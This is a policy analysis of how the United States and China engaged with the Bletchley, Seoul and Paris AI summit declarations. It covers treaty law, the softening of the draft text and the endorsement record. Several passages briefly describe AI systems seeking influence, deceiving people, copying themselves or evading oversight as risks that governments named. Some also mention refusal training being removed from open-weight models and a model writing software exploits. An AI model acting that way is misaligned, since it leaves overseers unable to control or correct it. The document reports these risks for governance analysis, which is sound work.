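# The United States, China and Frontier AI: What International Declarations Achieve

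## Frontier AI, the summit series and what a declaration is

International declarations on artificial intelligence are joint statements in which governments set out a shared view of AI's possible benefits and harms and how they intend to respond. They create no legal duties. Governments have issued the most prominent ones at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and will continue in Geneva in 2027. The United States and China matter more to these declarations than any other country because their companies build most of the world's leading AI systems.

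### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer for its user, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued at the first summit, similarly defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrow systems that could do comparable harm.

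A relative definition suits diplomats because it stays current as the technology advances, so they don't have to renegotiate the text. But readers can't tell from the wording alone whether a promise about frontier AI still covers a model that was the world's most capable a year ago.

Governments discuss several dangers from frontier AI. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, especially to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Accidents between rival states are crises that neither side wanted, such as when an AI-run military or cyber system malfunctions and the other side mistakes this for an attack. The Bletchley Declaration covers misuse and loss of control but not accidents between states.

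### Why the United States and China matter most

Training and running frontier models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, most of which are in the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is lower when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which by the group's middle estimate make up roughly a third of China's computing power.

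China does better in models than its share of chips would suggest. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double their 2024 total.

Analysts usually express the gap between the two countries as the time since an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one. The comparison mostly involves open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the leading Chinese developers release their models in this form. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the gap from a composite index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level that a publicly available American model had reached 93 days earlier.

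Other measurements show a wider gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, examined a Chinese model released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall abilities matched those of an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber skills, the lag was about four months. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

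Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or the questions can leak into its training data. On a well-known public test of software repair, CAISI scored the Chinese model at 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote itself and has not published, the scores were 42% and 78%. The tests also differ in difficulty, so these results do not prove that leaked questions inflated the public score, but they are a reason to treat the shortest estimates with some caution. CAISI also belongs to one of the two rival governments. From all these figures, a fair estimate is that China trailed by three to seven months in the second half of 2026, though companies' unreleased models could make the true gap larger or smaller. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could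 fall as much as nine months behind because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

Even nine months is a short time for one country to manage a danger alone. If an American model gains a hazardous skill this winter, a Chinese model will probably have it by the following autumn at the latest, and anyone may then be able to download it. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove that training. CAISI did not need to remove it from the Chinese model, which never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update,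 at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Neither government's safety rules can control the other country's models, including the American models that are still ahead. Each government also has reason to fear that restraint on its side will only help the other catch up or extend its lead.

### From "safety" to "impact"

The AI summit series is the main setting in which the United States and China have considered the same texts on the risks of frontier AI. Each host chose the official name of its meeting.

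| Date | Place | Host | Official name |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris | France, with India | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | India | AI Impact Summit |
| June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Switzerland | AI Summit |

Britain focused the Bletchley summit on severe risks from the most advanced models. South Korea kept safety on the agenda in Seoul and added innovation and inclusion alongside it. By the Paris summit, "safety" was no longer in the title, and France gave much of the meeting to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. India turned the discussion towards development and what poorer countries could gain from the technology. In August 2026, Switzerland set out only broad plans for the 2027 Geneva summit,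 according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

The change was one of emphasis. The Bletchley text opens with the opportunities of AI and includes a passage on helping developing countries, and safety remained one of many subjects at the later meetings. A likely reason for the change is that most governments have no domestic frontier developer to regulate. They come to a summit wanting access to the technology, and hosts who want high attendance plan the meetings around that.

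### Treaties and political declarations

Every joint text from these summits has been a political declaration. Legally, a treaty differs from a declaration in that its parties intend international law to govern it. A text's title does not by itself determine whether it is a treaty. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) explain in *The Concept of Legalization* that lawyers look for an explicit statement of intent and, if there is none, infer intent from the negotiating history, the form of the text and the nature of its promises.

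An agreement is more likely to be binding if its drafters use the language of duty (in English, usually "shall"), provide for ratification and a date of entry into force, and require registration with the United Nations. Vague undertakings with no standard of performance suggest the opposite, and the US State Department says they are often evidence that the parties did not mean to be bound. Lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Governments that want a purely political text therefore tend to say so, as they did in 1992 by putting "Non-Legally Binding" in the title of a statement of principles on forests.

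A state that breaches a treaty owes reparation to the states it has injured. If it refuses, international law allows them to take proportionate countermeasures, such as withdrawing trade concessions of equal value. A change of government or preference does not excuse the breach. If a state breaks a commitment made in a declaration, other governments can complain, shame it or retaliate politically, but they have no legal claim against it.

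Governments nonetheless often choose the weaker form knowingly. Abbott and Snidal (2000) emphasised in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states often prefer softer arrangements to precise, binding ones. One major attraction in this field is speed. By Raschka's dates, three successive versions of one leading American model appeared between June and December 2026, and few treaties go from first draft to entry into force even in several times that period.

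Ratification is another obstacle to a treaty. Under the US Constitution, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify one, and neither party can normally supply that many votes alone. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify. A declaration does not need ratification, so a minister or delegate can agree to it on the spot.

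A declaration is also easier to leave than a treaty, though the difference is smaller than it looks. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". But the party has to invoke the clause and announce its withdrawal, whereas a government that has lost interest in a declaration can stop acting on it without telling anyone. Joining a declaration therefore commits a government to little, so a long list of names is weak evidence of what any one of those governments will do.

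### Three scales for comparing texts

The distinction between treaties and declarations is too coarse for some purposes, because a treaty can be so vague that it demands almost nothing, while a declaration can be very precise. Abbott and colleagues therefore proposed rating international texts on three separate scales, so that a text can be high on one and low on another. *Obligation* is how far a text legally binds states. *Precision* is how clearly its rules state what a state must or must not do. *Delegation* is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court or an international agency, to interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes or make further rules. The table shows the two ends of each scale and the ratings of a treaty and a declaration from outside AI.

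| Scale | Low end | High end | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Helsinki Final Act (1975) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The parties expressly deny any intent to be bound | An unconditional legal duty | High | Low |
| Precision | No way to tell whether conduct complies | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain | High | Moderate to high |
| Delegation | Pure political bargaining | A court gives binding decisions | Low | Low |

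The Montreal Protocol is a legally binding treaty to protect the ozone layer. Its rules were precise, requiring industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying gases from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. Its delegation rating is low because the parties gave no outside body significant authority to implement those rules. They later added a procedure for dealing with states that did not comply, but it was far from being a court.

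In the Helsinki Final Act, the United States, the Soviet Union and most of Europe set out principles for their relations during the Cold War. The parties specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty, which put it at the bottom of the scale for obligation. Parts of it were still very exact, such as the provision that states announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Other parts, on human rights and cooperation, were much looser. Abbott and colleagues rate its precision "high" in a table that allows only high or low, but their text calls it "moderately precise", which fits better.

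Low precision does the most damage when delegation is also low. A vague domestic law causes little trouble because courts work out over time what it requires. Promises between states seldom come under a court with that power, so each government interprets a vague promise for itself, usually in its own favour. No one can show that a government has broken the least precise promises, because no conduct would clearly count as a breach.

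None of the scales measures whether a text works. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could use it to study whether binding texts are better obeyed. They also separated the form of a rule from how much it demands. In their example, drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A precise speed limit of 55 changes nothing, while a sign that reads "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40.

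## How the United States and China both came to sign at Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration was the first shared statement on frontier AI from a group of governments that included both the United States and China. Britain, as host, got both countries to sign with a text that did not call for either to change its policy. Britain also held the most sensitive discussion, about testing new models, in a separate session without China.

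### From "like-minded countries" to an invitation

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023 while visiting Washington. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised to bring together "key countries", which left open whether China would be invited. City AM's *Sunak in DC* quoted a more specific description from Downing Street, a meeting of "like-minded countries", though Sunak's spokesman denied that this meant an alliance against China and Russia.

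Some senior MPs in Sunak's own Conservative Party thought it a mistake to leave China out. Devlin (2023) reports in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* that Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and argued that the danger would cross borders unless every major country joined from the start. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to learn more about China's AI capabilities and to seek global standards. Garfinkel and Heim, researchers at the British research organisation GovAI, called the summit a possibly "fleeting" opportunity to bring China into global AI governance in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*

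On 10 August the government named two people to prepare the summit: Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford University, and Matt Clifford, who ran a firm that invests in technology start-ups. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) still listed China's participation as an open question. On 19 September James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed that Britain had invited China. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reports his argument that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Days later Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" exactly what part China would play, so Britain had issued the invitation before deciding which sessions China would attend.

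The invitation came just after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quoted her view that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit. She also accused Beijing of using technology to oppress millions of people, and wanted Britain to work with its allies instead.

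Sunak answered in a speech on 26 October. He accepted that inviting China was not the easy choice but argued that no serious AI strategy could ignore a leading AI power, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. His AI minister, Viscount Camrose, went further in City AM's *UK minister*, saying that the world would not be safe if China had one method of ensuring safety and everyone else had another.

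Truss's objection would have been serious against an agreement to limit dangerous models, because Britain could not check what Chinese developers did. It mattered less for the text the governments agreed, which contained very few commitments that China could break. But that text did not achieve what Camrose wanted either, because it explicitly allowed countries to keep different approaches to safety.

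### What Beijing wanted

Clifford and other members of the summit team travelled to Beijing to discuss the meeting. He recalled in a later ChinaTalk interview, *Matt Clifford*, that the task was "much more pushing on an open door" than they had expected. Staff at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, gave a presentation on risks that closely matched the lists circulating among Western safety researchers. It covered AI systems that copy themselves without human help, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Chinese government was also keen for its academics and some companies to attend.

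Clifford thought the timing had helped. In the autumn of 2023, China felt far behind in AI, and American export controls on chips seemed to be working. A government that believed it was ahead would have had less reason to talk. Chinese confidence recovered within months, and he doubted that even such a modest text would have been possible in May 2024. His willingness to credit the timing is more believable because he had an interest in presenting his mission as a success.

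In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested more calculating motives for China's participation. Safety talks could buy time for Chinese developers. If China's leaders decided that they could not keep pace with the United States, they might also favour strict international rules to slow the Americans down. Neither motive rules out real concern about AI safety. On 26 October, several Chinese academics, including the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel would not have been surprised if they had cleared it with officials first.

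Beijing accepted the invitation, but a week before the meeting Sunak could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*. The main irritant was the US Commerce Department's decision on 17 October to tighten its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The next day President Xi Jinping introduced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that called for cooperation between countries and opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) interpreted that last phrase as a reference to American policy and suggested that China was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute.

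China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. In his opening speech he defended the open release of AI models and asserted that all nations have a right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the chip controls. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua, emphasised the delegation's call for developing countries to have more of a say. Attending gave China a place among the countries that would write the rules, and a chance to criticise the chip controls in front of governments that had no part in them.

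### What Britain and Washington wanted

Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, and he could hardly call his summit global without China, the second-largest AI power. Britain's other aims for the declaration were modest at first. A week after the summit, Clifford told MPs that in the summer his team would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

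There is less evidence of what Washington thought about China's invitation. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, assumed that Sunak had obtained American consent. This is plausible, because Clifford described weekly contact with the White House and the Commerce Department, which became daily by the end.

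President Joe Biden's administration also made its own AI policy that week. On 30 October the White House issued an executive order requiring certain companies to tell the government about training runs and safety tests for advanced models that could threaten national security, according to Cuéllar's *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London, set out plans for an American AI safety institute inside the Commerce Department. Among other tasks, the institute would give regulators technical guidance on issues such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination by algorithms.

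Some journalists concluded that Washington had "upstaged" its host. Martin thought the British deadline had pushed the Americans to act. The two governments had at least coordinated. Emran Mian, the senior British official for digital technology, told the same committee that his department had "good conversations" with American officials before the order came out. Clifford saw the summit's categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, in the order as well.

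The United States arrived with a domestic policy on frontier AI and a plan for its own testing body, so it could agree to everything in the Declaration without doing anything more. It also had no intention of relaxing the chip controls in return for Chinese cooperation. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that Washington preferred to keep advanced AI among its allies and to set rules with a smaller group, such as the G7 club of rich democracies. The G7 had published a code of conduct for AI developers on the same day as the executive order.

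### A thin agreement for everyone and a thicker one for allies

The summit's design suited this preference. Clifford told ChinaTalk that it had a global layer, which the organisers said from the start would be "thin", and a Western layer that was "quite thick and getting thicker". Each layer produced its own text.

On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Declaration. The published text lists "the countries represented" instead of carrying signatures. New Zealand joined in October 2024. On 2 November, a smaller group met to discuss tests of new AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records the outcome, lists ten countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States), the European Union and ten companies. It does not list China or any Chinese company. Clifford counted nine developers,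 probably because he treated Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, which are listed separately, as one.

The second text is narrower. In it, participants recognised that developers and governments should work together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, before and after release. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models built in their countries. Depending on their circumstances, they planned to invest in their own ability to run tests. They also planned to share results with other countries where the developer would release the model, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Britain contributed its newly launched AI Safety Institute.

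British ministers described the result more firmly than the text justifies. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they reported a joint agreement that frontier models would undergo safety tests before and after release. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) adds that companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The testing statement acknowledges that developers have a responsibility to test and that outside evaluation is valuable, but no company promises in it to give access to an unreleased model. Companies may well have promised more at the summit. Sunak welcomed their agreement to deepen Britain's access in his closing speech, published as the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). But Clifford conceded to MPs that in theory the companies could "renege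 and walk away from it tomorrow".

### Was China in the room on the second day?

Reporters at the summit had good reason to think that China had left or been shut out. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants on 2 November, and Wu was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. At Sunak's closing press conference, one journalist asked why he had excluded China. Sunak did not answer directly but said that China's engagement was the outcome he had wanted.

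The next day China's science ministry gave a different account. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (3 November 2023), the ministry said Wu had been present on the Thursday, and it referred questions about the arrangements to the British government. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. The ministry would not say why China had not joined the testing agreement.

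Later accounts added to the confusion. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an analysis from the University of Southampton, placed Wu at the closed meetings of government leaders. Cuéllar, who attended the summit as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that China had joined the commitment to test models before release, but China is not on the official list.

Clifford's evidence to the committee explains most of this. Two meetings took place in parallel on 2 November. Sunak chaired one on security cooperation and model testing, with like-minded countries only. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired the other for ministers from all 28 countries. China took part in Donelan's meeting, where ministers agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks. Both stories were partly right, because Wu attended a ministerial meeting that day but not the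 leaders' session on testing. A British government photograph dated 2 November, reproduced by ChinaTalk, shows Donelan meeting Wu at Bletchley Park.

Clifford insisted that there had been no quarrel and that the organisers had always planned a session without China. He was defending his own summit, but Dowden had said much the same in public on the Wednesday, before the session. The meeting of like-minded countries that Downing Street had originally planned in effect became one part of a larger event.

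Clifford gave two reasons for leaving China out. One was that Western governments would not discuss intrusive security tests with a country outside their security partnerships. The other was that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets, so their governments did not need a common testing regime. The second reason is weaker now that anyone can download the leading Chinese models. Clifford thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same tests, but he hoped the standards behind them might converge.

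### How the draft became weaker

An early draft of the Declaration shows what changed in negotiation. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes from a version dated 16 October, which Britain had circulated to the countries attending. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. Several of the quoted phrases appear in similar form in the final text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*.

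| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI | AI "must be" safe and responsible | AI "should be" safe and responsible |
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and loss of control | The most significant risks "arise from" them | Substantial risks "may arise from" them |
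| How control fails | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Measuring AI systems | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

Most of the changes soften the text. The word "dangerous", which appears repeatedly in the quoted passages of the draft, is absent from the final version. The final version also replaces the idea that an AI system might itself seek influence with a more neutral phrase about human intent. It keeps the reference to catastrophic harm but changes "significant" to "serious".

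There is no public evidence that either China or the United States asked for these edits. Any of the 28 governments in the negotiation could have asked for "appropriate" instead of "clear". Clifford refused to tell MPs what individual countries had argued, but he named three subjects on which big questions remained: whether developers should release powerful models openly, how far "safety" should include harms such as bias, and what countries without AI companies should get from the technology. The definition of frontier AI had also been contentious.

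### Strong verbs for easy promises

In diplomatic texts, the main verb shows how far governments are committing themselves. The Declaration's verbs fall into four groups, from weakest to strongest.

| Verb | Times governments use it | What it does | Example from the Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, recognise, welcome | 7 | Acknowledges a fact or someone else's work | Welcoming existing international efforts on AI |
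| Affirm, reaffirm | 6 | States a shared belief | Developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
| Encourage | 1 | Asks others to act | "All relevant actors" should be open about how they handle harmful capabilities |
| Resolve | 4 | States what the governments themselves intend to do | Supporting an international network of safety research |

The order is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle. "Encourage" is a request for action, unlike "affirm", but the action is for others to take. "Resolve" is clearly the strongest because the governments use it for their own conduct, but it is weaker than "shall", which does not appear. The drafters used "must" once, to say that safety "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system, but they did not say who must consider it.

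The four resolutions commit governments to work together for safe AI, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support a research network, and to keep up a global dialogue while continuing research. All of these are forms of talking or studying, and both Washington and Beijing could accept them while giving up almost nothing. Openness about harmful capabilities would have been a real concession, but the declaration uses only the verb "encourage" for it and addresses the request mainly to companies. The declaration does not commit any government to stop, delay or inspect a model.

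### Words that let each country keep its policy

The Bletchley Declaration qualifies sentences that come close to requiring action. On frontier risks, governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The text gives no one else the power to decide when action is appropriate, so each government decides for itself, and one that studies a danger but does nothing about it has still kept its commitment. "Appropriate", in one form or another, occurs nine times in about 1,300 words.

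"Respective" has a similar effect in the passage on national policy, where governments agreed to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". The word means that each country has its own policy, where a reader might otherwise expect a common one. The same sentence also recognises that approaches may differ according to "national circumstances" and the laws that apply in each country.

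The signatories' policies differed widely in November 2023. The United States relied on voluntary company pledges and the new executive order. China had regulations that Clifford described as much more stringent than anything in the West, partly because the state controls speech. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and Britain was leaving most matters to its existing regulators. According to the UK government's summary, countries presented these frameworks to one another at the summit, and many agreed that they did not have to be uniform. Each framework could count as one of the declaration's "respective" policies, so each government could comply without changing its approach.

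Some passages contain several qualifiers. On regulation, governments "recognise that countries should consider the importance of" an approach that is proportionate and favours innovation. A country that considered this and then regulated heavily would still comply.

The drafters left out the hardest disputes. The Declaration does not mention chips, export controls, military AI or the open release of models, though Wu had raised the right to develop AI and open release in his speech that morning. These omissions let him criticise American policy and agree to the same text as the Americans a few hours later, but the Declaration did nothing to narrow the disagreements most likely to obstruct cooperation.

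Rivals often need hedged wording like this before they will sign the same agreement. If Britain had insisted on "clear" metrics or a common policy, each government would have had to consider whether it could meet the standard and whether the others would. The qualifiers allowed the United States and China to sign without having to trust each other.

### What was new

In the Declaration's most important sentence, the signatories recognise the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. American and Chinese experts had voiced such fears separately. At Bletchley their governments accepted the same description of the danger, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also agreed that problems of control could pose substantial risk,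 so their worries extended beyond criminals and terrorists.

By signing the Declaration, the United States and China also accepted that the capabilities of frontier models are "not fully understood" and therefore hard to predict. That is an awkward admission for two governments that were encouraging their companies to build such models, and it gives anyone who wants more testing an argument that neither government can easily dismiss.

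The sentence on catastrophic harm refers only to "potential" and gives no probability, date or threshold at which governments should act. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford for ChinaTalk, called the summit an "easy case" because agreeing that a new technology is important is much easier than agreeing on limits to it. Clifford accepted the criticism as fair, but argued that governments had put shared language in writing while China was willing and could return to it when relations were worse. This is a reasonable defence of a first text, though the text's value depends on whether anyone does return to it.

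At the ministers' meeting on the second day, all the countries present, including China, supported a "State of the Science" report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the writing. Each country would nominate an expert to an advisory panel, an arrangement Clifford cautiously compared to the UN's panel of climate scientists. The report could give Washington and Beijing a common account of the evidence, which they would need before agreeing to anything more demanding.

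### Scoring the two texts

On Abbott and colleagues' three scales, both of the summit's agreements rate near the bottom.

| Scale | Bletchley Declaration | Safety testing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low | Low |
| Precision | Low | Low to moderate |
| Delegation | Low | Low |

The Declaration has none of the usual features of a treaty, though it does not state that it is non-binding. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was "not a treaty" but a public statement that created no formal obligations.

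The Bletchley Declaration is imprecise because almost no conduct would clearly break it. The easiest item for an outsider to check is the plan to meet again in 2024, and even there the governments only "look forward" to the meeting. The allies' testing statement is slightly more precise. It identifies the kinds of risk that tests should cover and calls for testing both before and after release. But its governments mostly "plan", "explore" and "work towards", and it sets no standard that a model has to pass. The statement is more substantive than the declaration and assumes more trust between governments, but it is no more binding.

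Neither text gives an outside body power to interpret its promises or to judge whether a government has kept them. The scientific report comes closest to delegation, since governments asked independent experts to assess the dangers, but limited them to summarising existing research, without producing new findings or recommending policies.

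## Who signed and who refused at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

After Bletchley Park, the United States and China did not endorse the same summit text again until the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, 27 months later. China did not endorse either of the texts that governments agreed in Seoul in 2024, and the United States refused to endorse the one they agreed in Paris in 2025.

| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
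|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries (later 29) and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, by leaders | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
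| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 86 countries (later 89), the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes |

### Seoul: two texts without China

South Korea and Britain, the joint hosts in Seoul, divided participants into a small group and a large one, as at Bletchley. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of the small group met by video and issued the Seoul Declaration. They represented the same ten countries that Britain had listed on its safety testing statement six months earlier, plus the European Union. Australia joined the declaration but did not take part in the meeting, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

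The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' text in full, including its annex on the science of AI safety. In the annex, the leaders referred directly to the Bletchley testing session and announced a "shared ambition" to build a research network among "key partners", drawing on their AI safety institutes. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treated this as the moment when the institutes began cooperating on a significant international scale.

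The leaders also called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase Beijing would probably have resisted, but the hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session. The Asia Business Daily reported that an official in South Korea's presidential office told reporters the hosts had discussed invitations "mainly among those who attended last year's summit" at Bletchley Park. China had attended that summit, so the explanation only makes sense if the official meant the closed session on testing. South Korea in effect repeated Britain's choice without giving its own reason.

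The ministers' meeting on 22 May is harder to explain because China attended. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments present but not among those that adopted the statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that China was present but had not joined the agreements. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives signed the ministers' text, but the official list shows that they did not.

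The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which they did not join, was more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the points at which such risks would become severe if nobody took measures against them. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

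Outsiders could therefore check whether any proposals existed by February 2025. The UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that nations had "signed up to developing proposals", which is slightly stronger than the ministers' own "plan" and "ambition". The ministers also limited their role in setting up risk-management frameworks to "commercially or publicly available" models, so a government could leave out military systems and still follow the text to the letter.

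Neither Beijing nor the hosts appear to have explained publicly why China did not endorse the ministers' statement. Its provisions on testing are a more likely obstacle than its language on values, since the ministers did not repeat the leaders' phrase about democracy, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both endorsed the statement. The ministers took over part of the testing agreement that a smaller group of allies had reached at Bletchley, which had left China out. They repeated its phrase about an "increasing role" for governments in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models, and planned to share test data and write common testing guidelines through their safety institutes. China would have been endorsing a programme that other governments had designed.

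Timing may also have mattered. Clifford doubted that China would have accepted even the Bletchley text by May 2024. If he was right, China may have refused this statement, but nobody has shown that it did. The hosts may instead have negotiated it among countries they already expected to agree.

### Paris: China accepts, Washington and London refuse

More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to the Paris summit, whereas Britain had limited Bletchley to about 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. CSIS thought the size of the Paris meeting made consensus much harder to reach.

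Published endorser counts vary. The official list attached to the AI Action Summit (2025) statement names 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Some reports described these 60 endorsers as "60 countries". CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, Climate Action counted 63 signatories, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64. Late additions could explain the higher figures.

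The Paris text barely covers the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley. It omits catastrophic harm, cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control. Governments wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and they commended the two earlier summits. But the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those "to information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or manipulated content. They did not mention thresholds for severe risks, although the Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for these by the Paris summit.

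Most of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest. The governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories to study its effects on work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign a text it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

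The text had several attractions for China, including some points its delegation had pressed at Bletchley. Governments favoured "open AI models", promised to help poorer countries build their own capacity and backed new work on AI at the United Nations. They also listed the World AI Conference, which China hosts every year in Shanghai, among the next milestones. China endorsed the statement despite its references to human rights and gender equality, which it could accept because the text did not require it to change anything.

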